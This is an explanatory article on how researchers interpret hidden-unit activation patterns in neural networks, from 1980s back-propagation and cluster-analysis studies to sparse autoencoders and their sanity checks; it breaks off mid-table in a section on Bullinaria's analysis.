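# Hidden-unit activation patterns as representations in connectionist networks and in networks that control agents

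## Hidden units and why their activity was called representation

A connectionist network, or artificial neural network, is a collection of simple processing units joined by weighted connections. Some units receive the input and others produce the output. Most networks also have units in between, called hidden units. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are correct, but the trainer doesn't specify what the hidden units should do. Since the 1980s, researchers have recorded the activity of hidden units in trained networks and tried to work out what, if anything, it stands for.

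The usual starting point is a 1986 chapter, *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, in which Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams set out a procedure for training hidden units, now called back-propagation. They described what the units came to hold as internal representations of the input. The procedure is calculus and nobody disputes it, but their description is harder to assess and makes sense only once it is clear how the network works.

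### Units, weights and activation patterns

At any moment a unit has an activity, which is a single number. Hinton (1989), in *Connectionist Learning Procedures*, writes the total input to unit j as

xⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢ yᵢ − θⱼ

Here yᵢ is the activity of a unit i that feeds into unit j, wⱼᵢ is the weight on the connection from i to j, and θⱼ is the threshold of unit j. The formula multiplies each incoming activity by its weight, adds up the products and subtracts the threshold. An active unit i pushes unit j's activity up if wⱼᵢ is positive and down if it is negative.

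A second function turns the total into an activity. A threshold unit, the simplest kind, has activity 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. Back-propagation needs a function with a usable slope, so Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams mostly used the logistic function,

yⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^(−xⱼ))

which climbs smoothly from 0 to 1 and passes through 0.5 where the total input is zero. Many authors replace the threshold with a bias, which is the same number with its sign reversed. A unit with a positive bias is on unless something turns it off.

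A hidden unit is neither an input nor an output of the network, and the trainer sets no target value for it. Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski chose the name by analogy with hidden Markov processes, statistical models in which an unobserved state produces the observed data. In the simplest arrangement, the units form layers, and activity passes one way, from the input units through one or more hidden layers to the output units.

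In *Parallel Distributed Processing*, the two-volume collection that contains the back-propagation chapter, Rumelhart and McClelland (1986) describe the state of a network at one moment as a list of numbers, one for each unit. An activation pattern is the part of that list that belongs to a hidden layer, for one input at one moment. If each hidden unit has its own axis, every activation pattern is a point in what researchers call activation space. For three logistic units, whose activations lie between 0 and 1, the space is a cube. Nobody can picture the space for eighty units, but distances and directions in it are still well defined, and most of the later methods of analysis use them.

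Hinton's reason for looking at activity rather than weights is that the weights hold a network's long-term knowledge, while the states of the units normally hold its short-term knowledge. After training, an ordinary network's weights are the same for every input, so anything that stands for the current input must be in the activity.

### The argument from similarity

According to Rumelhart and colleagues, a network with only input and output units has no internal representation and must rely on the coding supplied by the outside world. Such a network maps similar inputs to similar outputs, where two input patterns are similar to the extent that they overlap. This happens because each output depends on one weighted sum of the inputs, as the first equation shows, and two patterns that share most of their active units give similar sums. This is often useful because it lets the network respond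 reasonably to patterns that were not in its training data. It becomes a defect when a task requires similar inputs to have different outputs.

A standard example is exclusive-or. The network has two input units, each on (1) or off (0), and its output should be 1 if exactly one of them is on. The inputs 00 and 11 differ in both places but need the same output, while 00 and 01 differ in only one place but need different outputs.

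No choice of weights lets a single threshold unit compute exclusive-or directly from two inputs. Suppose the unit has weights a and b, and outputs 1 when its weighted input exceeds a threshold θ and 0 otherwise. For 00 to give 0, θ must be at least zero. For 10 and 01 to give 1, a and b must each exceed θ, so a + b must exceed 2θ, and therefore θ, because θ is not negative. But for 11 to give 0, a + b must not exceed θ, which is a contradiction.

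Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had analysed such limits in 1969 and had also noted that a layer of hidden units between input and output could overcome them. If the layer is large enough and has the right connections, there is always some recoding of the inputs in it from which the output units can produce the required answers. Rumelhart and colleagues used "recoding" and "internal representation" interchangeably here. With binary inputs, one such recoding simply gives every possible input its own hidden unit, so that the network works like a lookup table. Knowing that a suitable recoding exists therefore gives very little indication of which one a trained network will have.

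### Exclusive-or with one hidden unit

A single hidden unit is enough to compute exclusive-or if the input units also connect directly to the output unit. In the network that Rumelhart and colleagues built by hand, every connection from an input unit has a weight of +1, and the connection from the hidden unit to the output unit has a weight of −2. The hidden unit has a threshold of 1.5, and the output unit has a threshold of 0.5. The four cases are as follows:

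| Input | Sum into hidden unit | Hidden unit (on above 1.5) | Sum into output unit | Output (on above 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 2 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

The hidden unit comes on only when both inputs are on, and then it cancels their effect on the output unit. With just the two original inputs, the four cases are the corners of a square. The two "yes" cases are at opposite corners, so no straight line can separate them from the two "no" cases. The hidden unit gives the output unit a third input, and the cases become the points (0,0,0), (0,1,0), (1,0,0) and (1,1,1). This moves the case where both inputs are on out of the plane of the square, so a flat surface can separate "yes" from "no".

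The lift moved 11 away from 01 and 10. It also moved the two "no" cases, 00 and 11, from two steps apart to three. A useful recoding has to make cases with different answers separable, but it doesn't have to put cases with the same answer side by side.

A second hand-built network in the same volume does bring the two "no" cases, 00 and 11, together. It has two hidden units, thresholds of practically zero, weights of +1 and −1, and no direct connections from input to output. If each hidden unit takes +1 from a different input and −1 from the other, it comes on only when the first of these is on and the second is off. The inputs 00 and 11 then both produce the hidden pattern (0,0), so they are a single point in activation space, while 10 and 01 produce (1,0) and (0,1).

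So networks can solve the same task with different hidden codes. The hidden pattern alone determines the answer in the two-unit network, but not in the one-unit network, where the hidden unit is off for both 00 and 01 even though they need different answers. Someone who recorded only that unit would see that it detects when both inputs are on, but would find no evidence that the network computes exclusive-or.

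### Error for a unit without a target

Building these networks by hand takes insight into the task. The hard problem in the 1980s was to produce the hidden units by training instead. Learning is straightforward in a network without hidden units, because the trainer knows the correct value of every output and can adjust each weight accordingly. The trainer has no such correct values for hidden units.

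Back-propagation derives an error for it from the errors further on. Training starts with an example whose correct output the trainer knows. In a forward pass the input sets off activity layer by layer until the output units have their values. Each output unit then gets an error signal, which is its target minus its actual activity, multiplied by the slope of its activity function at that point. In a backward pass, every hidden unit j gets an error signal from the units k that it feeds:

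δⱼ = yⱼ (1 − yⱼ) Σₖ δₖ wₖⱼ

The sum adds the error signals of the units that unit j feeds into, each multiplied by the weight of the connection from j. The factor yⱼ(1 − yⱼ) is the slope of the logistic function, so a unit that is almost fully on or off gets only a small correction. Each weight then changes in proportion to the receiving unit's error signal times the sending unit's activity.

Suppose that a hidden unit has an activity of 0.5 and feeds two output units. The first output is too low, with an error signal of +0.1, and the weight to it is 2. The second is too high, with an error signal of −0.05, and the weight to it is −1. Multiplying each error signal by its weight gives +0.2 and +0.05. Both products are positive because more activity in the hidden unit would raise the first output and lower the second. Their sum, 0.25, is multiplied by the slope, which is also 0.25, to give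 the hidden unit an error signal of +0.0625, so its weights from active inputs increase slightly.

Hinton acknowledges that Paul Werbos, Yann Le Cun and David Parker independently found variants of this procedure. Hinton and Sejnowski had already trained hidden units by a different method in their Boltzmann machine, whose units switch randomly and settle to an equilibrium.

The formula has no term specifying what a hidden unit should detect. Each correction adjusts the unit's weights to reduce error, and what the unit comes to detect depends on thousands of these corrections and on the starting weights. Rumelhart and colleagues had to start with small random weights, because hidden units with identical weights would receive identical corrections and never become different. Hinton says that the learning procedure must implicitly decide what the hidden units should represent. The experimenter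 finds out what they represent by examining them after training.

The 1986 simulations gave plenty of reason to examine hidden units, because correct answers alone did not reveal which solution a network had learned. A network with one hidden unit, trained on exclusive-or, reached one solution after 558 sweeps through the four patterns. Its hidden unit came on when neither input was on, a kind of mirror image of the researchers' own design. Networks trained to tell a block letter T from a block letter C in any position and orientation developed quite different detectors in separate runs. In one run, the hidden units detected the protruding end of the T. In another, each hidden unit was on by default and switched off if the letter touched its patch of the image. A T switched off 21 units and the more compact C switched off 20, and the network used only that difference to tell them apart.

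### Local and distributed representation

In *Distributed Representations*, another chapter of the 1986 collection, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart call a representation local if each item has its own unit, and distributed if many units code each item and each unit helps code many items.

A small simulation from the back-propagation chapter contains both local and distributed codes. The network has eight input units, of which exactly one is on at a time, and eight output units that must copy the input. The input and output codes are therefore local, but the three hidden units between them are too few for a local code, so the hidden layer has to use a distributed one. In the run that Rumelhart and colleagues report, the second hidden unit was fully on for four inputs and off for the other four, so its activity alone never identified the input. They had expected a binary code, with each input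 at its own corner of the activation cube. After training, four inputs were at the corners of one face, and the other four were halfway along the edges of the opposite face, with one hidden unit at 0.5.

Distributed codes were appealing because they help a network generalize. Hinton and colleagues use the example of learning that chimpanzees like onions. If the patterns for chimpanzee and gorilla share many active units, the weight changes that link the chimpanzee pattern to onions also alter the effects of the gorilla pattern, so the network's estimate that gorillas like onions rises too. With one unit per animal, the modeller would have to add a separate process to produce this generalization. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, training also naturally tends to produce distributed codes on hidden units.

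Hinton later warned that "local" and "distributed" describe a relation between a network and the vocabulary used to describe what it represents, so the same network can be local under one vocabulary and distributed under another.

For example, the chapter's parity network has four inputs and four hidden units, and it must report whether the number of active inputs is odd. After training, the hidden pattern depended only on how many inputs were on: 1111 for none, 1011 for one, 1010 for two, 0010 for three and 0000 for four. As a code for the number of active inputs, these patterns are distributed. But the second hidden unit is on only when no input is on, the fourth when at most one is, the first when at most two are and the third when at most three are. The same activity is therefore a local code if the input is described in terms of "at most so many", because each unit then has its own meaning.

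### From hidden units to internal representations

Before presenting their results, Rumelhart and colleagues remarked that it is interesting to ask what hidden units a network develops, and they called this "the question of what kinds of internal representations the system actually creates". They gave no argument for treating the two questions as one, and within their chapter they hardly needed any, because "internal representation" there means a recoding of the input in the hidden units. The collection's general framework likewise treats the pattern of activation over the units as what the system is representing at any time.

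It is natural to call hidden patterns representations in a network like the one for parity. The network has no direct connections from input to output, so the hidden pattern must carry whatever information the answer depends on. But calling a pattern a representation ordinarily implies more than that it carries information. It also implies that the pattern stands for a particular thing, and that it affects the rest of the system as it does because it stands for that thing. Philosophers have proposed several criteria for this.

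Some cases in the chapter make it hard to equate hidden activity with internal representation. The networks often had more hidden units than they needed, and some of these units went unused. An unused unit still has an activity for every input, and that activity may well vary with the input in some orderly way. If hidden activity is internal representation by definition, the unused unit's activity is part of the representation, even though the network would give the same answers without it. Most of the chapter's examples have hidden units with simple interpretations, but the chapter warns that this is not typical. Much more often, it says, especially when a network has units to spare, the individual units "are not readily interpreted", and what matters is the pattern over all of them.

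It is safer to call an activation pattern, or some feature of one, a *candidate* representation when an analysis has proposed that it stands for something but nobody has tested its role. In 1986, hidden-unit activity was equated with representation, which made every hidden unit a candidate. The most direct way to examine a candidate is to find out which inputs activate a single unit, as Hinton did with a network that had learned two family trees.

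## What single hidden units respond to

Researchers can find out what activates a hidden unit in two ways. They can read its incoming weights, or they can present every input in turn, record the unit's activity, and look for what the inputs that activate it have in common. The second method is much like recording from a single neuron, and researchers borrow the term "receptive field" from physiology, where it means the inputs that affect a neuron. With either method, the researcher then gives the unit a label, such as "edge" or "grandparent". The label is a guess about what the unit represents, and some of these guesses turned out to be much better than others.

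### Hinton's family trees

The two methods are equivalent for the network that Hinton (1986) trained on family relationships in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*. The facts came from an English and an Italian family tree, each with twelve people. The trees have the same shape, so every English person has an Italian counterpart. Each fact consists of a person, a relationship and a second person. Given the first person and the relationship, the network had to turn on the output unit for every person who completes the fact. Colin has two aunts, for example, so "Colin" and "has aunt" should turn on two output units.

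The network has 24 input units for the first person and 12 for the relationship. The person units feed one group of six hidden units, and the relationship units feed another group of six. Both groups feed a central layer of twelve hidden units, which feeds another layer of six, which feeds the 24 output units. Exactly one person unit is on at a time, so every pair of people is equally similar in the input. Hinton chose this coding so that nothing in the input would indicate, for example, that Colin is young or English.

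Because only one person unit is on at a time, the weighted sum that reaches each of the six person-coding hidden units is just the weight from that person. A hidden unit's 24 incoming weights therefore amount to a list of its responses to the 24 people. To make these weights easier to interpret, Hinton shrank every weight by 0.2% after each update, so that a weight stayed large only if it kept reducing the error. Shrinking weights is equivalent to penalising the sum of their squares, and two half-sized weights have a smaller sum of squares than one full-sized weight, so two units sometimes ended up doing together what one could have done alone.

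Of the six person-coding units, the first mainly separated English from Italian people, a distinction most of the others did not code. The second coded a person's generation, with intermediate activity for the middle generation. The sixth coded the person's branch of the family. Neither generation nor branch appeared explicitly in the training facts.

None of the six units for the first person coded that person's sex. All twelve relationship terms fix the sex of the second person (an aunt is always a woman), so the first person's sex adds nothing. One of the six relationship-coding units coded only the second person's sex. Hinton suggests that a term like "spouse" would have made the first person's sex worth coding. The hidden units coded the properties that the answers depended on, which need not include those an observer would think of first.

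The two trees contain 104 facts. Hinton trained the network on 100 of them and tested it on the other four, then repeated the procedure from different random starting weights. The network got all four right in one run and three in the other. It could not have done this by linking people who had often appeared together, because in training the first person in each test fact had appeared with other people but never with the correct answer. The network also had a slight tendency to activate the correct person's counterpart in the other family, which is expected if the two families share most of their code.

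The test gives some reason to think that training extracted the structure of the families, though eight answers are not many. It measures the performance of the whole network, so it doesn't isolate the contribution of the generation unit.

Hinton proposed listing the people for whom a unit is active, to avoid questions about whether the network really understands what "old" means. Each unit then divides the people into two sets, and a good collection of units makes divisions that help to express the regularities of the domain. On this view, a label such as "generation" is the researcher's name for a division that proved useful.

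### Hidden units that resemble neurons

Physiologists had been labelling neurons by their preferred stimuli for decades, so it was natural to compare neurons with hidden units. One comparison concerned area 7a, a region of the monkey's posterior parietal cortex. An object's image moves across the retina whenever the eyes move, so the brain has to combine the positions of the image and the eyes to work out where the object is relative to the head.

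Andersen and Zipser (1988), in *The role of the posterior parietal cortex in coordinate transformations*, describe recordings from monkeys whose heads were fixed while their eyes moved to different points on a screen. A typical neuron responded to stimuli on one patch of the retina, and the strength of its response depended on where the monkey was looking. They modelled the firing rate as a product,

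A = G(eye position) × W(retinal position)

where W is the response profile across the retina and G is a gain that scales it. They never found a neuron that responded to one place relative to the head wherever the eyes pointed. If area 7a codes such places, it must do so across many neurons.

Their network had a 10 × 10 grid of retinal input units, four input units for eye position and a single hidden layer. They trained it with back-propagation to output the location of the stimulus relative to the head. After training, the hidden units behaved much like the neurons. Each responded to a fixed region of the retina, and for most units a plot of the response against horizontal and vertical eye position was roughly a tilted plane.

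Andersen and Zipser trace the multiplication to the shape of the logistic function, which a hidden unit applies to the sum of its inputs. On the lower part of the function, where the curve bends upward, a visual stimulus adds more activity if the eye-position input has already raised the sum. On the straight middle part, the stimulus adds the same amount at every eye position, so the gain effect disappears.

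The hidden units matched the recorded neurons well but not completely. Zipser (1989), in *The Back Propagation Technique For Modeling Cortical Computation*, reports that the total response was a planar function of eye position in every hidden unit and in 80% of the neurons. With background activity subtracted, 55% of the neurons' responses were planar or steadily changing, compared with 78% or 36% of the hidden units' responses, depending on which output code the experimenters chose. The network also did not produce the peaked gain profiles that Andersen and Zipser found in 22% of the recorded cells.

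Some neurons in area 7a have complicated receptive fields with several peaks, and some of the model's hidden units have similar fields. But three of the most complex fields that Zipser shows for the model come from untrained units. Their shapes result from the random starting weights, and training tended to smooth such fields into a single peak. The resemblance between these neurons and the hidden units is therefore very weak evidence of what the network learned.

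The resemblance is also not good evidence that the brain learns by back-propagation. In *A more biologically plausible learning rule for neural networks*, Mazzoni, Andersen and Jordan trained a network on the same problem with a form of reinforcement learning, and it behaved like both the back-propagation networks and the neurons. The similarity seems more likely to come from the task and the general layout of inputs and outputs, which the successful models share.

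### Edge detectors that do not detect edges

Many neurons in the visual cortex respond best to a bar or edge of light at a particular angle. Sidney Lehky and Terrence Sejnowski's network, which estimated the curvature of a surface from its shading, cast doubt on the usual conclusion that these neurons detect the boundaries of objects.

Sejnowski and Lehky (1987), in *Neural Network Models of Visual Processing*, give an early account of the model. They generated 2,000 images of smooth, curved surfaces lit from various directions. A point on a curved surface has two principal curvatures, the largest and the smallest, which lie at right angles. The network was trained to output both curvatures and their orientation, whatever the direction of the light. It had 27 hidden units, 24 output units and 122 input units modelled on cells that compare the brightness at a point with that of its surroundings.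 After about 40,000 training trials, its outputs had an average correlation of 0.9 with the correct values.

Sejnowski and Lehky left sharp boundaries out of the training images, so shading was the network's only cue. Most of the hidden units still had elongated regions of positive and negative input weights, much like the neurons that physiologists called edge or bar detectors. Anyone who tested these units with bars of light could easily have given them the same label.

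The outgoing weights showed what the hidden units did. Some units had weights that distinguished between output units for different orientations, so they supplied information about the direction of greatest curvature. Others distinguished positive from negative curvature, and so convex from concave surfaces. A few units with circular receptive fields appeared to carry information about the ratio of the two curvatures. Sejnowski and Lehky called a unit's pattern of outgoing connections its projective field. Lehky and Sejnowski (1988) concluded in *Network model of shape-from-shading* that a neuron's function is difficult to deduce from its receptive field alone.

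The hand-built exclusive-or network is a smaller example of the same point. If the outgoing weight of its single hidden unit were +2 instead of −2, the unit would still respond to exactly the same inputs, so its receptive field would not change. But its contribution to the output would be reversed, and the network would compute ordinary "or", with the output on whenever at least one input was on.

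Outgoing weights are informative here because the experimenters fixed the meaning of every output unit in advance. In a network with many hidden layers, most hidden units feed other hidden units, whose meanings are also unknown. Even in the shading network, some receptive fields were irregular, and Sejnowski and Lehky thought that combinations of units might carry information that no single unit revealed. Several units developed no pattern of connections, and about 20 of the 27 were enough for full performance. Deliberately removing units, called lesioning, is a separate and more demanding test.

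### Bands of activity

Looking only at the inputs that drive a unit hardest ignores most of its behaviour. Hinton's generation unit had three meaningful levels of activity, and a search for its preferred input would have found one of them. A 1995 study by István Berkeley, Michael Dawson and colleagues took the whole range of a unit's activity into account. Berkeley, in *What the #$*%! is a Subsymbol?*, later set the method out in five steps:

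1. Train the network, using what Dawson and a colleague had called value units.
2. Freeze the weights, present every training pattern again and record the activity of each hidden unit.
3. Plot one dot per pattern along a line that represents the unit's activity, with random vertical scatter so that the dots do not hide one another.
4. Look for separate bands of dots.
5. Find the input properties that all the patterns in a band share, called definite features. A definite feature is either a single input with the same value throughout the band or a pair of inputs that are always equal or always opposite.

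A value unit has a Gaussian activation function, a bell-shaped curve. Its activity is highest at one total input and falls on both sides, whereas the activity of a logistic unit keeps rising as its input increases.

The network's task was to judge 576 simple logical arguments, such as "If A then B; A; therefore B". It had to report the type of each argument and whether the argument was valid. It had 14 input units, ten hidden units and three output units. One hidden unit, number 8, turned out to have a very simple code:

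| Band of unit 8 | Patterns in the band | Mean activity | Shared property |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 192 | 0.03 | The first premise uses "or" |
| B | 192 | 0.11 | The first premise uses "if … then" |
| C | 192 | 0.82 | The first premise uses "not both … and" |

"Not both" activates this unit, but the difference between 0.03 and 0.11 also distinguishes the other two connectives. Calling the unit a "not both" detector, based only on what activates it, would miss that difference.

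Berkeley also reports that the bands of all ten units together worked much like a rule of inference. Every valid argument of the form "If A then B; A; therefore B" produced the same combination of bands. The properties tied to that combination were almost exactly those that the textbook rule requires. The one substantial exception was that the network did not check whether the conclusion and the second part of the first premise were both negated or both unnegated, which nothing in the training set required it to do.

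Because the method relies on value units, the bands could come from the activation function rather than the task. Berkeley says that the method was designed specifically for value units and that distinct bands are common with them. But bands can also appear without a Gaussian activation function. Hinton's generation unit was logistic and had three levels. In the logic task, the inputs are all on or off, so a unit can receive only a limited number of different totals, whatever its activation function.

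The Gaussian activation function affects which patterns fall in the same band. A value unit is highly active only when its total input is within a narrow range, so the patterns in its top band must all produce nearly the same total. A logistic unit is almost fully on for any large total, so its top band can mix patterns with very different totals. A value unit's bottom band can also mix such patterns, because totals far above and far below the Gaussian's peak both give an activity near zero. Bands found in value units may therefore look different in a logistic network trained on the same task.

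### One unit, several features

Berkeley says that many of the other hidden units were much harder to label as a whole than unit 8, because their bands had complex sets of properties that differed markedly from one band to the next. In unit 3, 456 of the 576 patterns fell into a band near zero with no definite features. A second band depended on how the letters in the premises and the conclusion were related. A third depended on those relations and on several other properties, including the connective.

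The main difficulty with interpreting units one at a time is that a unit may respond to several apparently unrelated features, so no single label can describe it adequately. Researchers now call such units polysemantic. They are common in large networks, including the language models behind chatbots.

An influential explanation is superposition, the idea that a layer can code more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap. Suppose two hidden units, whose activity can be negative, code three features. Feature A produces the pattern (1, 0), B produces (−0.5, 0.87) and C produces (−0.5, −0.87), which can be drawn as three arrows of equal length, 120 degrees apart. To read off a feature, a later unit multiplies the current pattern by that feature's arrow, number by number, and adds up the products. If only A is present,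 the reading for A is 1 and the readings for B and C are −0.5, so later units that treat negative totals as zero correctly detect A alone. If A and B are both present, their readings each drop to 0.5. If all three are present, the patterns cancel to (0, 0), the same pattern as when none is present.

The scheme works well as long as the features rarely occur together, but neither hidden unit has a sensible label of its own. The first is at 1 for A and at −0.5 for both B and C. Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to copy lists of feature values through a hidden layer with fewer units than features. The networks coded only the most important features when features were often present, but coded more features than they had hidden units when features were rare.

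If superposition is the problem, the remedy is to look for the directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train on the activation patterns of the first. It turns an activation pattern h into a much longer list of feature values f, and then tries to rebuild h from that list:

f = max(0, Ah + a)  ĥ = Bf + b

In the standard version, training adjusts A, B, a and b to reduce ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ. The first term is the error in rebuilding the pattern. The second penalises feature values above zero, so that only a few features are active for any input. The columns of B have a limited length, because otherwise training could shrink every feature value and enlarge B to compensate. Each column is the direction of one feature.

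Bricken and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied the method to a layer of 512 units in a small language model and obtained more than 4,000 features. Many of these were far easier to label than the units. For instance, separate features responded to DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text.

A feature that is easy to label may still be a product of the autoencoder rather than of the network. To check this, Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. For a layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, and autoencoders with about 131,000 features each, only about 30% of the features were shared between runs. They concluded that the features are a useful way to divide up activation space but should not be taken as a complete list of what the model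 uses.

Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, were more optimistic. They paired each feature from one run with its closest partner in another and, with suitable design choices, reached an average similarity of 0.80, where 1 means identical. The two results could both hold, since the average over all pairs can be high even if many individual pairs fall short of a strict match. An analyst relying on a particular feature therefore still has to check whether it reappears in other runs.

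The other check is to apply the method to an untrained network. Heap and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, trained autoencoders on language models with random weights. In many settings, the features had interpretability scores similar to those of features from trained models. This happens because text has structure of its own, and a random network preserves some of it. For example, a feature can respond to one particular word even if the language model was never trained.

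*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov et al., 2026) compared fully trained autoencoders with versions that had some parts fixed at random values. The partly random versions scored nearly as well on several standard measures. On artificial data whose true features were known, trained autoencoders recovered only a small share of those features, even though they reconstructed most of the activity.

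Some extracted features may still be real products of training, but a clear label is weak evidence that they are. Comparison with an untrained network, which Zipser included for a handful of receptive fields in 1989, should be routine.

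## Similarity between activation patterns

A unit that helps represent several things is hard to label, so researchers can compare whole activation patterns instead. They record the pattern for each of many inputs and measure how close the patterns are in activation space. If the patterns for "dog" and "cat" are close, and both are far from the pattern for "eat", the network seems to represent dogs and cats similarly, whatever the individual units represent. These distances became standard evidence about hidden layers in the late 1980s, and the philosopher Paul Churchland based a theory of meaning on them.

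### Building a tree from distances

Hierarchical cluster analysis turns a set of distances into a tree. In an invented example, a network with two hidden units processes sentences word by word. The word "dog" occurs twice, with hidden patterns (0.85, 0.05) and (0.95, 0.15), which average to (0.9, 0.1). Averaging over every occurrence of three other words gives (0.8, 0.3) for "cat", (0.5, 0.5) for "rock" and (0.1, 0.7) for "eat".

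The next step is to compute the distance between every two averages. The usual choice is Euclidean distance, the length of a straight line between two points:

d(p, q) = √ Σᵢ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²

For "dog" and "cat" this is √(0.1² + 0.2²), or 0.22. The six distances are:

| | cat | rock | eat |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.22 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| cat | | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| rock | | | 0.45 |

The procedure merges the two nearest items, here "dog" and "cat", and repeats until one group is left. After the first merger, it needs a distance between a group and a single word, which can be defined in several ways. Complete linkage uses the farthest member of the group, so the animals are 0.57 from "rock". Since "rock" is only 0.45 from "eat", those two merge next, and the two pairs then merge at a distance of 1.00. Single linkage uses the nearest member, so the animals are only 0.36 from "rock". "Rock" therefore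 joins the animals next, and "eat" joins last.

The two trees come from the same patterns, but only one separates the nouns from the verb. A split that disappears under another linkage rule is therefore poor evidence about the network. The clustering procedure also produces a tree from any set of points, including random ones, so a tree alone is not evidence that the patterns have structure. It is informative only if its branches match a distinction that the analyst did not introduce.

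### Letters and sounds in NETtalk

An early and influential use of the method was on NETtalk, a network that learned to read English aloud. In *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) moved a seven-letter window through the text, one letter at a time. The network had to output the phoneme (the basic speech sound) for the middle letter, using the other six as context. The version they analysed had 80 hidden units and got 95% of the phonemes right on a thousand common words.

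About a fifth of the hidden units were highly active for any given letter. One unit responded only to vowels, but most were involved in more than one regularity. Sejnowski and Rosenberg suspected that the layer was organised by letter-to-sound correspondence, such as "c" pronounced as in "cat". They averaged the hidden patterns for each correspondence and clustered the resulting 79 patterns with complete linkage.

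The top split in the tree separated all vowels from all consonants. Below it, the vowels clustered mainly by letter and the consonants more by similarity of sound. The split between vowels and consonants could not have come directly from the inputs, because each letter had its own input unit at each position in the window.

The output units, however, coded phonemes by articulatory features that the experimenters chose. Vowels used units for height, consonants used units for types such as "stop" and "nasal", and the stress units also treated the two classes differently. Training a network to produce such different outputs is likely to separate vowels from consonants in its hidden layer. The separation shows that training organised the hidden layer to suit the task, but it is weaker evidence that the network discovered a linguistic category on its own.

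Sejnowski and Rosenberg repeated the analysis on three networks with different random starting weights. The trained weights were completely different, and the two researchers could not find units in different networks that had the same function. Surprisingly, the three trees still had the same hierarchy, apart from some details. The networks were alike in the relations between patterns, which an analysis of single units would have missed.

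### Nouns and verbs in Elman's sentence predictor

In *Finding Structure in Time*, Jeffrey Elman (1990) trained a network to predict the next word in a stream of 10,000 two- and three-word sentences, which a program had generated from 29 words. Each word had its own unit in the input and in the output, so neither code separated words into categories or indicated that "dog" is more like "cat" than like "eat". The 150 hidden units received the current word and their own previous activity, so their pattern also depended on earlier words.

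Elman averaged the hidden patterns for each word over all its contexts and clustered the 29 averages. Verbs formed one branch and nouns the other. Verbs that need a direct object were separate from verbs that never take one. The nouns divided into animate and inanimate, the animate nouns into humans and animals, and the animals into large and small. Nouns for edible things and breakable things had their own groups. The network had no access to the things the words named, so all this structure had to come from word order, a task James McClelland compared to learning a language by listening to the radio.

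Averaging is a weak point in this analysis, as Tony Plate pointed out to Elman. The hidden pattern for a word depends heavily on the preceding words, and words of the same category tend to follow the same kinds of word. The average patterns for "dog" and "cat" therefore reflect much the same earlier words, and could be similar even without learning. Elman responded by clustering the patterns for every occurrence of every word, more than 27,000 of them. No occurrence of a word fell in a branch that belonged to another word.

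The check is useful but doesn't fully answer Plate's objection. All occurrences of "dog" activate the same input unit, so their patterns might well cluster together in an untrained network too. Clustering an untrained network's patterns would have been a better control.

In a further test, Elman replaced "man" with a new word, "zog", whose input pattern the trained network had never received, and ran the sentences through without further training. In the new tree, "zog" was where "man" had been. Elman compared this to a person guessing the meaning of an unfamiliar word from its context. But back-propagation changes a weight only if the sending unit is active, so the input unit for "zog", which was always off in training, kept its random starting weights. The information that placed "zog" among the humans must have come through the hidden layer's memory of the preceding words. The test is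 good evidence that the hidden patterns code context, which makes it awkward to call them representations of words. Elman wrote that it is incorrect to treat them as word representations in the conventional sense.

Chater and Conkey (1992), in *Finding Linguistic Structure with Recurrent Neural Networks*, repeated Elman's experiment and got a much less tidy tree. Nouns and verbs were poorly separated when they averaged activation patterns by current word, as Elman had, but the categories were clear when they averaged by the next word. This makes sense for a network trained to predict the next word. Their network also predicted less accurately than Elman's, with an error of 0.2 against his 0.05, so poorer training may explain part of the difference.

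Chater and Conkey also did a cluster analysis without the network. For each word, they computed the probability of every possible next word from the text, then clustered the words by these probabilities. The resulting tree was very similar to the one they had obtained by averaging the hidden-unit patterns for each word. They concluded that the hidden patterns reflect the statistics of the training sequences quite directly. On this account, Elman's categories are still in the hidden layer, and the network still had to learn the statistics. But the tree doesn't show that the network learned anything about nouns beyond where they occur.

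### Exceptions in the wrong branch

The researchers in these studies judged a tree mostly by whether it made sense to them. Bullinaria had a stricter test in *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks*, because his network had an ability that the tree didn't show. The network was a modified NETtalk with 300 hidden units, trained on 2,998 one-syllable words. It correctly pronounced all of them, including the irregular ones, and 98.8% of a standard set of 166 invented words.

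Clustering the average patterns for the 65 main letter-to-sound correspondences gave sensible results. Vowels, consonants and silent letters were mostly in separate groups, with a few oddities such as the ordinary "k" sound among the silent letters. Bullinaria then clustered the individual patterns for 72 words containing the letter "i". The two branches seemed to separate the long vowel in "tribe" from the short vowel in "hit", but some words were in the wrong branch. "Pint", which has the long vowel, was with "tint", and "give", which has the short one, was with "gibe". Words ending in "-ind", such as "find", were also misplaced. The tree matched the rule that a final "e" lengthens the vowel before it, so anyone who relied on the tree would wrongly conclude that the network had learned the rule but not the exceptions.

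Most pairs of patterns were about equally far apart, so the tree was built on small differences. The average distance between two patterns was 3.8 among the 72 words, with a standard deviation of 0.8, and 4.0 among the 65 averages, with a standard deviation of 0.6. Bullinaria attributes the similar distances to the tendency of points in a space with many dimensions to spread out as evenly as possible. Reducing the hidden layer to 30 units, close to the minimum for the task, still left the exceptions in the wrong branches.

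Average activation patterns can also be misleading. For words with the letter "o", the average patterns for the different pronunciations were closer to one another than to the patterns for the individual words that were averaged.

The main reason for the errors is that the network doesn't compute Euclidean distance. A difference between two patterns affects an output unit only in so far as it changes the unit's weighted sum. Suppose that the output unit for the long vowel has weights of 10, 0 and 0 from three hidden units and a threshold of 5, and that three words have these patterns:

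| Word | Hidden pattern | Total input to the long-vowel unit | Distance from "pint" |
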